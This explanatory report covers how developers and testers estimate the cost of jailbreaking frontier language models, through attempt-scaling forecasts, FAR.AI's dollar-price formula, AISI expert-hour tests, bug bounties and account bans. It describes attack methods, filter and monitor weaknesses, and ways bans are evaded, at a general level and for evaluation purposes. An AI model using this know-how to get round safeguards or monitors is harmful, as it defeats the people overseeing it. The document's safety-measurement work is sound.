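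The exponent b also probably changes with the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured an exponent that rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Extending a straight line fitted to early attempts would then make refusals look more durable than they are. The paper proposes a distribution of difficulty with fewer extremely hard requests than a power law implies. Biroli fitted this distribution to two small Qwen models, using 100 variations of each request and 300 answers to each variation, or 30,000 answers per request. The fitted distribution predicted the unbroken share for up to 10,000 variations, with one answer to each, to within a factor of about 1.2 on average. The method of Feng, Liu and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. However, Biroli's fit used more answers per request than the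 attack it predicted.

This is good evidence against a fixed exponent for those models, but the test used only 400 requests. Biroli points out that once an attack has broken nearly all the requests in a finite set, the rest of the curve depends on the single hardest one. The curve then drops steeply because the set has run out of hard requests, so the drop is not evidence about requests outside the set. The success rates also warrant caution. People who checked a sample of one model's answers considered only 14% of those flagged by the main judge to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The predictions held up under both judges.

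### Forecasting rare failures in deployment

A developer also needs to know whether a commitment will fail on any of the millions of different queries that users send. With a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). Finding such failures by direct sampling is impractical, because it would take about three billion samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reduce the work by concentrating the sampling on partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure.

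Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead use the worst queries in a small test to predict how bad the worst query in a large deployment will be. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if the model refused every time the testers tried the query.

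The method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern known as Gumbel and convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

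If the assumption holds, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the worst of 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under this pattern it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10<sup>−2.7</sup>, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 10<sup>−1.8</sup>, or 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries might easily produce no failures, but the probabilities measured in it can still be used to predict that the worst of 100,000 queries would work about once in 60 tries.

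Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

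The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that looked for a key term anywhere in the answer, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 queries to 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but could not check this. The forecasts are precise enough for a developer to predict that a rare failure is likely to appear after release, but not to rank two models whose forecasts differ by a factor of five.

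### Where extrapolation fails

**The attacker changes method.** All these predictions assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who learn from previous failures, and Jones and colleagues test only attackers who don't adapt. If a new method raises p from 0.0001 to 0.1, the average number of attempts needed falls from 10,000 to ten, and no curve for the old method could have predicted that drop. Switching between known variants of an attack can also help the attacker (*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, 2026), and jailbreaks can make failures much more common than they are on ordinary inputs (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026).

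**The attempts are not independent.** If the prompt never changes and the model always gives the same answer to it, 100 attempts amount to one. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in an early version of their experiment and recommend counting the distinct answers. The data behind the power-law fits has a milder problem, because Hughes and others stopped working on each request once an attempt succeeded, and made their attempts in batches of 60. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the effect on their results minor.

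**The company bans the account.** Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of triggering a ban. The chance of succeeding before the ban is p ÷ (p + 0.05 × (1 − p)), which is 69% for p = 0.1, 17% for p = 0.01 and 0.2% for p = 0.0001. In the example with easy and hard requests, an attacker with one account per request could never break more than about 35% of them, no matter how long the curve for unlimited attempts keeps rising. An attacker who can open new accounts doesn't face this limit, but would need about six on average for p = 0.01, and the cost of finding a jailbreak should include their price. Bans protect the hardest requests most, because those take the most attempts.

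An update to the model can raise or lower p for every request at once. For example, later stages of training made Tulu 3 easier to break, so a curve measured on one version may not hold for the next. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities as real queries arrive, which would let a developer revise the forecast while the model is in use.

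## Estimating the dollar price of a reusable jailbreak

A universal jailbreak takes little effort to reuse, so its price is mostly the one-off cost of finding it. FAR.AI estimated this cost for four leading models in July 2026, and *AI Security Leaderboard* gives the formula, settings and error rates behind the estimates.

### 1,500 attacks on four models

The four models were Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. FAR.AI tested them using only prompts, with each company's filters and monitors in place.

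The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Software chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red team member put together another 500 by hand. All 1,500 attacks were fixed, meaning their wording didn't change in response to the model's answers.

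The test requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Half stated a harmful purpose. The other half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed them.

Running every candidate on every request would have taken more than two million conversations, so FAR.AI screened the candidates in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

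| Stage | Requests | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

A candidate that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

### From attempts to dollars

The price formula describes a budget-conscious attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and takes candidates in random order. The attacker tries each one on eight requests, tests the promising ones on many more, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The expected cost is:

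price = cost per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × duplicate correction

The cost per attempt is what the company charges for the text that goes into the model and comes out of it.

Each candidate first goes through a screen of eight attempts. The share s that works on at least four of them goes on to a full test of 103 attempts, which includes the first eight, so the average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + s × 95. This short screen loses few good candidates. One that works on 75% of requests passes 97% of the time, while one that works on 10% passes about once in 200.

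The figure of 103 comes from a power calculation, the standard way to work out how many observations a test needs. FAR.AI wanted at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate whose true success rate is only 75%, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one whose rate is 85%. On a normal curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 20% lies more than 0.842 above it. A single yes-or-no result with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). So:

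attempts needed = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.85 − 0.75)]²

= [(0.712 + 0.301) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 102.6, which rounds up to 103

However, the formula's pass mark is lower than this calculation requires. It is 78 successes out of 103 (75%, rounded up), so a candidate with a true rate of exactly 75% would pass nearly half the time. Limiting that chance to 5% would require a pass mark of about 85.

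The average number of candidates searched per success is estimated as the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass both tests. If two in a pool of 100 would pass, the formula gives an average of 50 candidates per success.

The last factor corrects for successes that are minor variations on one idea. FAR.AI measures the overlap between two candidates as the number of building blocks they share, divided by the number of different blocks in the pair. (Blocks common to every candidate don't count.) If each candidate has three blocks and two are the same, the overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The full version gives more weight to candidates that are likelier to pass, but for n equally strong successes with an average overlap of r, it reduces to:

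duplicate correction = 1 + (n − 1) × r

Two successes with an overlap of 0.5 give a correction of 1.5, and two identical successes give a correction of 2, which counts them as a single success.

For example, suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 10% of candidates pass the screen, and the pool of 100 contains two successes with an overlap of 0.5. Then:

attempts per candidate = 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5

price = $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5 ≈ $66

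Without the screen, every candidate would take 103 attempts and the price would be about $386.

The duplicate correction is debatable, because an attacker who draws at random from this pool finds a working candidate just as quickly whether or not the successes resemble each other. The correction makes more sense if the attacker has a different pool, or if the developer may block one jailbreak and everything similar to it.

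The correction for overlap also keeps the price from falling much as the number of successes grows. Suppose the average overlap is 0.2 and the number of successes in a pool of 1,000 rises from 10 to 100. The number of candidates per success drops from 100 to 10, but the correction factor rises from 2.8 to 20.8, so the price falls by only about a quarter.

### Prices for the four models

The table shows the universal jailbreaks that random search found, FAR.AI's headline average cost, and the formula's estimate for each domain.

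| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks found | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Headline average | $58 | $278 | Over about $14,000 | Over about $14,000 |
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
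| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

A test without jailbreaks would have missed most of these differences. When FAR.AI gave the models all 360 requests without a jailbreak, ten times each, Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave harmful answers to one request, and Grok 4.5 to 15. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked equally strict on this test, but no candidate jailbreak worked on one of them, while a working jailbreak for the other cost a few hundred dollars.

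A headline average is the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so Grok 4.5's 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply a total of about $3,650. The domain figures differ because their formula estimates what an attacker would spend to find the first jailbreak, including the longer reliability test and the duplicate correction. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24, while the formula gives $206.

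The $24 is also lower than the model's overall average of $58. A jailbreak that works in several domains counts in each domain's average but only once in the overall average. If a tester spends $100 in each of five domains and finds the same five jailbreaks in all of them, the average is $20 per jailbreak within each domain and $100 overall.

The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain. The same announcement describes it as enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested, but in the full results, no candidate passed the biology test against Grok 4.5.

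These prices are better evidence about the companies' products than about the commitments in the models' weights. Anthropic's system blocked every plain request before Claude Fable 5 could answer, so the test provides little evidence of what the model would have done without that protection. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, biology was the only domain where the system blocked more than 3% of plain requests and the only one where no jailbreak worked. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks in chemistry even though OpenAI's system blocked fewer than 3% of plain requests there, so its training or later checks probably contributed more to that resistance.

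In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave gives two reasons for the strong results in biology. Developers worked on biological safeguards first, and they need about a year of testing and revision to make a safeguard reasonably robust. Dangerous questions are also easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry.

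A developer can also raise the price of a jailbreak by blocking harmless questions. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. The formula doesn't include such blocking, which customers would consider a drawback.

The estimates apply to models available in July 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has November results for two newer models. In its chemistry tests, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can't be converted into the price of a universal jailbreak, because they don't show whether an attack that works on one request would work on the others.

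### What "more than $14,000" means

When no candidate succeeds, the formula divides by zero. FAR.AI therefore replaces the zero with the largest expected number of successes still reasonably consistent with finding none, using a statistical shortcut called the rule of three.

As with repeated attempts at one request, the chance that N random candidates all fail is about e<sup>−Np</sup>, where p is now the share of all possible candidates that work. This chance is 5% when Np = −ln(0.05), or about 3, so after N failures in a row a tester can be 95% confident that p is below 3/N. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the limit is 0.3%, and an attacker would need to try at least 333 random candidates on average to find one that works.

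This still allows for many undiscovered jailbreaks, because 0.3% of more than 100 million possible combinations is at least 300,000. The limit also applies to the average search, and some attackers will be luckier. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 candidates, at less than a third of the average price.

The $14,200 figure probably overstates what the test showed. It comes out the same with no screen as with eight screening attempts, yet when nearly every candidate fails, screening should cut the attempts per candidate from 103 to little more than eight. The published figure seems to include the cost of the full test for every candidate. Scaling it by 8/103 gives a lower limit of about $1,100. On that figure, the two strongest models would still cost at least 1.9 times as much to break as Gemini 3.1 Pro in its most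 expensive broken domain, but the gap between models would be far less than a hundredfold.

The figure is also the same in all 12 cases without a success, even though the companies charge different prices per attempt, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Whichever limit is right, it applies only to fixed attacks from this pool. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them for every model and request would have cost too much. Adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. In the interview, Gleave says that all the models can still be broken with enough effort.

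The price also leaves out the work of building the toolkit and the cost of getting banned. Gleave thinks bans are a weak obstacle at present because resellers make new accounts easy to get. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 before a customer can use the latest model. Losing one deposit would cost an attacker more than the formula's estimate for Grok 4.5 in any domain where the model was jailbroken.

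### A judge that misses successes

FAR.AI used another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to score each answer separately on whether it complied, whether it was relevant to the request, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass on all three.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the judge against 600 answers they labelled by hand. Its verdicts matched theirs 89.0% of the time. It counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes.

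A jailbreak has to score at least 75% to count, so the successes the judge misses can make an effective jailbreak fail. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and would usually fail.

The misses can't be spread that evenly, though. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed in the explosives domain even though the judge missed 27% of successes there. The expert's candidates also produced ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3, the previous version. The judge may be better at recognising the fuller answers that a strong jailbreak produces. Even so, finding no jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in the cyber domain, where the judge missed only 11.4% of successes.

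Nobody knows how often the judge misses successes on the strongest models, because none of the 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the 600 turned out to be a real success. The labellers first marked five GPT-5.5 answers as successes that the judge had missed, but they reversed all five in a second review, which they did without seeing the earlier verdicts. This review covered only the 84 answers on which the judge and the labellers had disagreed, so it could only raise the judge's apparent accuracy.

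### How the settings change the price

FAR.AI recalculated the prices with different settings. The number of screening attempts made the most difference. The table shows the median price across the five domains.

| Screening attempts | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 (the published setting) | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

The price also depends on how finely the attacker wants to distinguish a reliable jailbreak from a borderline one. FAR.AI varied this margin so that the full test required between 21 and 441 attempts instead of 103, and the price changed roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

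Raising the standard of success from 60% to 90% lowered the estimated price. This can't be right for a real attacker, because any jailbreak that meets the 90% standard also meets the 60% one. The estimate fell partly because the power calculation requires about 142 attempts for a 60% standard but only 25 for a 90% one. The estimated price therefore depends partly on statistical choices that have nothing to do with the model.

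The ranking of the models is much more dependable than the dollar prices. At every setting, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break, Gemini 3.1 Pro came next, and the other two never broke. FAR.AI cautions that its prices are a relative measure of difficulty for attackers who don't have its toolkit.

### What an expert adds

Of the expert's 500 candidates, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 63 and 18 of the 1,000 random ones. FAR.AI describes this as roughly a tenfold gain, but the expert's pool was half the size. The expert's success rate was about 12 times as high for Grok 4.5 (77% versus 6.3%) and about 26 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro (46% versus 1.8%).

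An attacker with this expert's judgement would need one or two candidates on average to break Grok 4.5, and two or three to break Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert didn't tailor the candidates to any model or domain, so tailored ones might do better.

According to Gleave, much of the skill is common sense. An expert avoids combining techniques that do the same job, and knows from experience which versions tend to work. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several domains at once. But they tended to succeed on the same models and domains as the random ones, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two pools' success rates. The expert was better at exploiting known weaknesses, but found no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

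FAR.AI's prices don't include the expert's time. For the two weaker models, the queries are so cheap that this time would probably be the larger expense.

### Google DeepMind's objection

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. A jailbreak that produces a vague or mistaken answer does less harm than one that gives an attacker working instructions they couldn't get elsewhere.

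FAR.AI concedes that it checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help an attacker. It replies, citing the study by Zhu and colleagues, that the jailbreak tax disappears as models improve, but even the most capable Claude model in that study lost some accuracy. FAR.AI argues more convincingly that the gap between models is too large for differences in answer quality to explain, that the test left out some of the most powerful attacks, and that any universal jailbreak in such dangerous domains is a reason to improve the safeguards.

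FAR.AI's grading method strengthens Shah's objection. The team drew its list of harmful details for each request from the answers of a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, and an answer could pass with half of those details. A successful jailbreak therefore shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave information an attacker could largely have got from a free model. Gemini may have given more, but the test didn't measure that.

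The comparison between models holds despite the objection, because all four faced the same requests and grading. Two of them withheld answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave. But the objection does mean that $278 is the price of a jailbreak whose value to the attacker is unknown.

Developers don't agree on how to judge severity either. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that one company may treat a jailbreak as a top priority while another, shown the same kind of output, replies that it doesn't plan to fix it. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale. It would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, much as security teams already rate software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). FAR.AI's test directly measures how widely a jailbreak works, and FAR.AI plans to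 assess capability more in later versions of the leaderboard.

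## Expert hours as a measure of strength

FAR.AI's prices leave out the time a person spends finding the jailbreak. AISI measures that time directly by having testers pose as attackers and recording how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must reliably extract forbidden answers that are nearly as accurate as those a similarly capable model would give without safeguards.

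### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes to break, because a publicly known attack still worked on it. The later one took over seven hours and required a new attack. AISI attributes this kind of progress to extra layers of protection, including better refusal training, real-time monitors and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

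Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives further comparisons from his team's work at AISI. The table combines them with the first one.

| What differs | Harder to break | Easier to break | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes | 40 |
| Domain, for the same model | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 30 |
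| Provider, for recent models | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 10 |
| Access | Closed models | Open-weight models | 15 |

The gap between domains in a single model is nearly as large as the gap between the two systems. A developer that quotes only the biology figure is therefore reporting its best-defended domain. Even within one domain, AISI found some malicious requests that a system answered without a jailbreak.

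Davies calls the time to a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. One reason for caution is that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve, so a system that takes seven hours to break today is probably stronger than one that took seven hours a year ago.

### The 2026 models

AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final safeguards worked.

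OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a less exact figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and these jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Ten hours of expert time would cost $2,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. FAR.AI's fixed attacks on the same model implied a price above $14,200 in the cyber domain. The two results are compatible because AISI could adapt its attacks and had information that outsiders lack. It knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, could read the reasoning of the model monitoring conversations, and saw immediately how the filters classified each message.

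OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, and tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The blocking software provided nearly all the protection. With it switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% solved without the jailbreak. With it on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after further fixes.

The published figures for Claude Fable 5 give the total effort spent on attacks. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. In a separate test, the firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to make an older Claude model running behind Fable's safeguards produce ransomware, and failed. Soon after Fable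 5's launch, SecurityWeek reported an alleged jailbreak, which Anthropic disputed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of searches for jailbreaks but gives no figure in expert hours. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that unlock forbidden behaviour without damaging the model's abilities, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and then added protections against these jailbreaks.

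The card also reports a test of the models' own refusals, in which OpenAI ran several models without their filters on a fixed set of attack prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, which exaggerates the gap. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra had learned more than how to recognise one attacker's style. This is a large improvement in the trained commitment, though nobody has expressed it in expert hours.

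### Why seven hours and 1,700 hours can both be right

Anthropic reports much larger numbers for its Constitutional Classifiers. These are filters trained on examples that a model generates from written rules about what Claude may discuss. Anthropic says participants in a bug bounty for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A detector that uses little compute reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier, which examines questions and answers together. Participants in the bounty had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. Nobody got all eight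 answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One participant took 30 hours to find a partial jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than five of the questions.

AISI's seven hours is the time to a first success, while the 1,736 hours is the total for everyone who took part, including those who found nothing. For example, 58 people working 30 hours each would total 1,740 hours, even if one of them succeeded at the end.

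The averages that Cunningham and colleagues report for successful attacks have the opposite problem, because they leave out the hours spent by people who failed. In tests of the older design, for example, participants found four universal jailbreaks in an average of 27 hours each, by their own estimates.

A simple model puts the two kinds of figure on the same scale. Suppose every hour of work has the same small chance of success, whoever does it, and let m be the mean number of hours per success. Then:

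chance of no success in T hours = e<sup>−T/m</sup>

This probability falls to 5% when T is about three times m, which is the rule of three that FAR.AI used. So if 1,700 hours pass without a full success, a tester can be 95% confident that m is at least 1,700 ÷ 3, or about 570 hours.

One success gives a range instead. Suppose the bounty for the first generation took 3,700 hours in all. The lower end of the range is the mean at which one success or none would happen only 2.5% of the time, which requires an expected 5.57 successes. The upper end is the mean at which even one success would happen only 2.5% of the time, which requires an expected 0.0253. So:

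lower end = 3,700 ÷ 5.57 ≈ 660 hours

upper end = 3,700 ÷ 0.0253 ≈ 146,000 hours

The upper end of the range is about 220 times the lower end. A single success shows that the system can be broken, but the average number of expert hours needed to break it remains almost unknown. The table applies the same model to other results.

| Result | Mean hours per success, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Successor classifiers: no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours | At least 570 |
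| First generation: one in 3,700 hours (assumed total) | 660 to 146,000 |
| Claude Fable 5: none in 1,000 hours | At least 330 |
| 10a Labs: no success in 20 hours | At least 7 |
| AISI: first success after 7 hours | 2 to 280 |

The 20-hour test barely rules out the possibility that an expert could break the system in seven hours on average. AISI's comparisons are also less certain than they look if each figure comes from a single attack. Under this model, the times measured for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of paired tests, and by a factor of ten or more in about 18%, so the tenfold difference between providers could easily be luck. For the two systems released six months apart, the public attack worked on one and the other required a new attack, which is better evidence of progress than the difference in hours.

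The same uncertainty affects comparisons between Anthropic's systems. Cunningham and colleagues rank them by the number of serious jailbreaks, including partial ones, per thousand attempts. The older design had 13 in 695,000 attempts, and the newest had one in 198,000. If the newest system were only as strong as the older one, it would still have had about a 12% chance of allowing one or no serious jailbreaks in that many attempts.

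The model's biggest flaw is the assumption that every hour is equally productive. Suppose 100 people each spend 17 hours on a system, but 98 of them have no chance of breaking it. The other two would each need 20 hours on average. Those two put in only 34 hours between them, so the group has an 18% chance of spending 1,700 hours and finding nothing. The formula would give a minimum of 570 hours for a system that either of those two could break in an average of 20. Total hours from a bounty are therefore weak evidence about what a skilled attacker would need, unless the organiser also reports how the time was divided and who spent it.

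### What moves the figure

Publishing an attack can cut the time needed from hours to minutes without any change to the system, as the ten-minute result shows. Anyone reporting expert hours should therefore give the date of the test and say whether the tester started with known attacks.

Experience with a particular developer also reduces the hours needed. The private firms that test OpenAI's models have worked on several launches and built up knowledge of its policies and safeguards that a newcomer would have to spend time learning. Inside information, such as AISI had for GPT-5.6 Sol, probably reduces the hours further. A test done with this information shows what a very well-informed attacker could do, and may make the system look weaker than it would be against an outsider.

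Prizes affect who takes part and how hard they try. Anthropic's top reward was $35,000. If a full success takes at least 570 hours on average, participants could expect at most about $61 an hour from that prize, though partial successes also earned money. This may be too little to keep the best specialists working for long. Anthropic also found that giving participants sample questions and marking criteria improved their submissions, so the instructions can affect the result.

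The number of expert hours reported depends on how testers count them. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the total from query logs, divided into five-minute blocks, but asked participants how long each successful attack had taken to develop. The logs average about 114 attempts an hour, which suggests that software sent many of them. The total from the logs may leave out time participants spent thinking away from the keyboard, and a script running overnight could add hours to it.

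Automation makes human time a less useful unit. Before settling on the successor, Cunningham and colleagues tested another design, and the bounty produced no universal jailbreak for it. Expert attackers outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. An automated search later broke a system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack. The search had a modest cost, but many of its queries were flagged.

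Developers now run such searches themselves. OpenAI spent over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost about $2.1 million at an assumed $3 an hour. That figure covers the whole search, and an attacker who needs only one jailbreak could stop much sooner.

OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its search on GPT-6 Astra. This is lower than the figure for the older model, but it counts only the computation by the model under attack, not by the models that wrote the attacks. OpenAI also says its newer attacking software finds more for the same computation, so the lower figure doesn't show that it tested the newer model less. GPU-hours have the same weakness as expert hours because their value depends on the attacker's skill, even when the attacker is a program.

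### What detection adds to the bill

Tests usually let attackers fail without penalty. When AISI tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI selectively disabled some protections and enforcement so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately. Anthropic gave later bounty participants access that didn't use up paid credits. These arrangements help testers find more flaws in the time available, but the hours recorded don't reflect some of the obstacles and expenses a real attacker would face.

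A real attacker is fairly easy to notice. Some people in Anthropic's bounty used their free access for other purposes, so Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries blocked. The 198,000 attempts must therefore have included more than 9,900 blocked queries. The newest system blocks 0.05% of queries in ordinary traffic, so an attacker triggers the filters at least 100 times as often as the average user.

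According to OpenAI's system cards, an account that reaches a risk threshold may go to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then restrict, suspend or ban the account. With GPT-6 Astra, it can also make the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. The system therefore becomes harder to break as an attacker keeps trying, and tests on unrestricted accounts don't measure this added difficulty.

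Adding bans to the other costs gives:

total cost = hours × hourly rate + queries × fee + accounts × price per account

accounts needed = queries × share flagged ÷ flags allowed per account

Suppose an expert charges $200 an hour, a query costs $0.05 and a new account costs $50. The filters flag half of all queries, and the company bans an account after 50 flags. The table compares an automated search that takes two hours to set up and sends 10,000 queries with an expert who works for seven hours and sends 700.

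| Cost | Expert | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | $1,400 | $400 |
| Query fees | $35 | $500 |
| Total without bans | $1,435 | $900 |
| Replacement accounts | $350 (7 accounts) | $5,000 (100 accounts) |
| Total with bans | $1,785 | $5,900 |

Bans raise the cost of the attacker's cheapest option from $900 for the automated search to $1,785 for the expert. The automated search then costs more than three times as much as the expert. All the inputs are assumptions, but bans will generally add much more to the cost of attacks that rely on large numbers of queries than to the cost of an attack that an expert has mostly worked out in advance.

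Flagged queries also give the developer a record of the attack, which makes the jailbreak easier to block. The effort an attacker spends per useful answer then depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working, and the time needed to find it doesn't measure that.

A company can raise these costs by banning accounts after fewer flags, but it will then ban more honest customers. OpenAI acknowledges that account enforcement is imprecise and that its systems may flag legitimate security work. It offers verified researchers separate access to the more sensitive capabilities. This lets it restrict everyone else more tightly, but an attacker who takes over a verified researcher's account would face weaker restrictions.

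## Whether larger models cost more to break

A larger model performs more arithmetic for every token, so attacking it takes more computation even if the attacker needs no more attempts. The extra computation comes from running the model and is unrelated to its refusals. To find out whether size strengthens a commitment, researchers have to count the attempts or training examples an attacker needs. The evidence so far suggests that size helps both developers who train a model to resist attacks and attackers who can fine-tune it.

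### Compute per attempt and number of attempts

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three sizes of the open-weight chat model Qwen2.5 Instruct. The table gives the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets. B stands for billion weights.

| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Rise in compute, 0.5B to 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 8.2 (99%) | 13.4 (98%) | 22.8 (94%) | 2.8-fold |
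| Iterative | 15.5 (99%) | 33.9 (97%) | 38.9 (97%) | 2.5-fold |
| Gradient | 20.0 (99%) | 173.7 (81%) | 399.7 (73%) | 20-fold |

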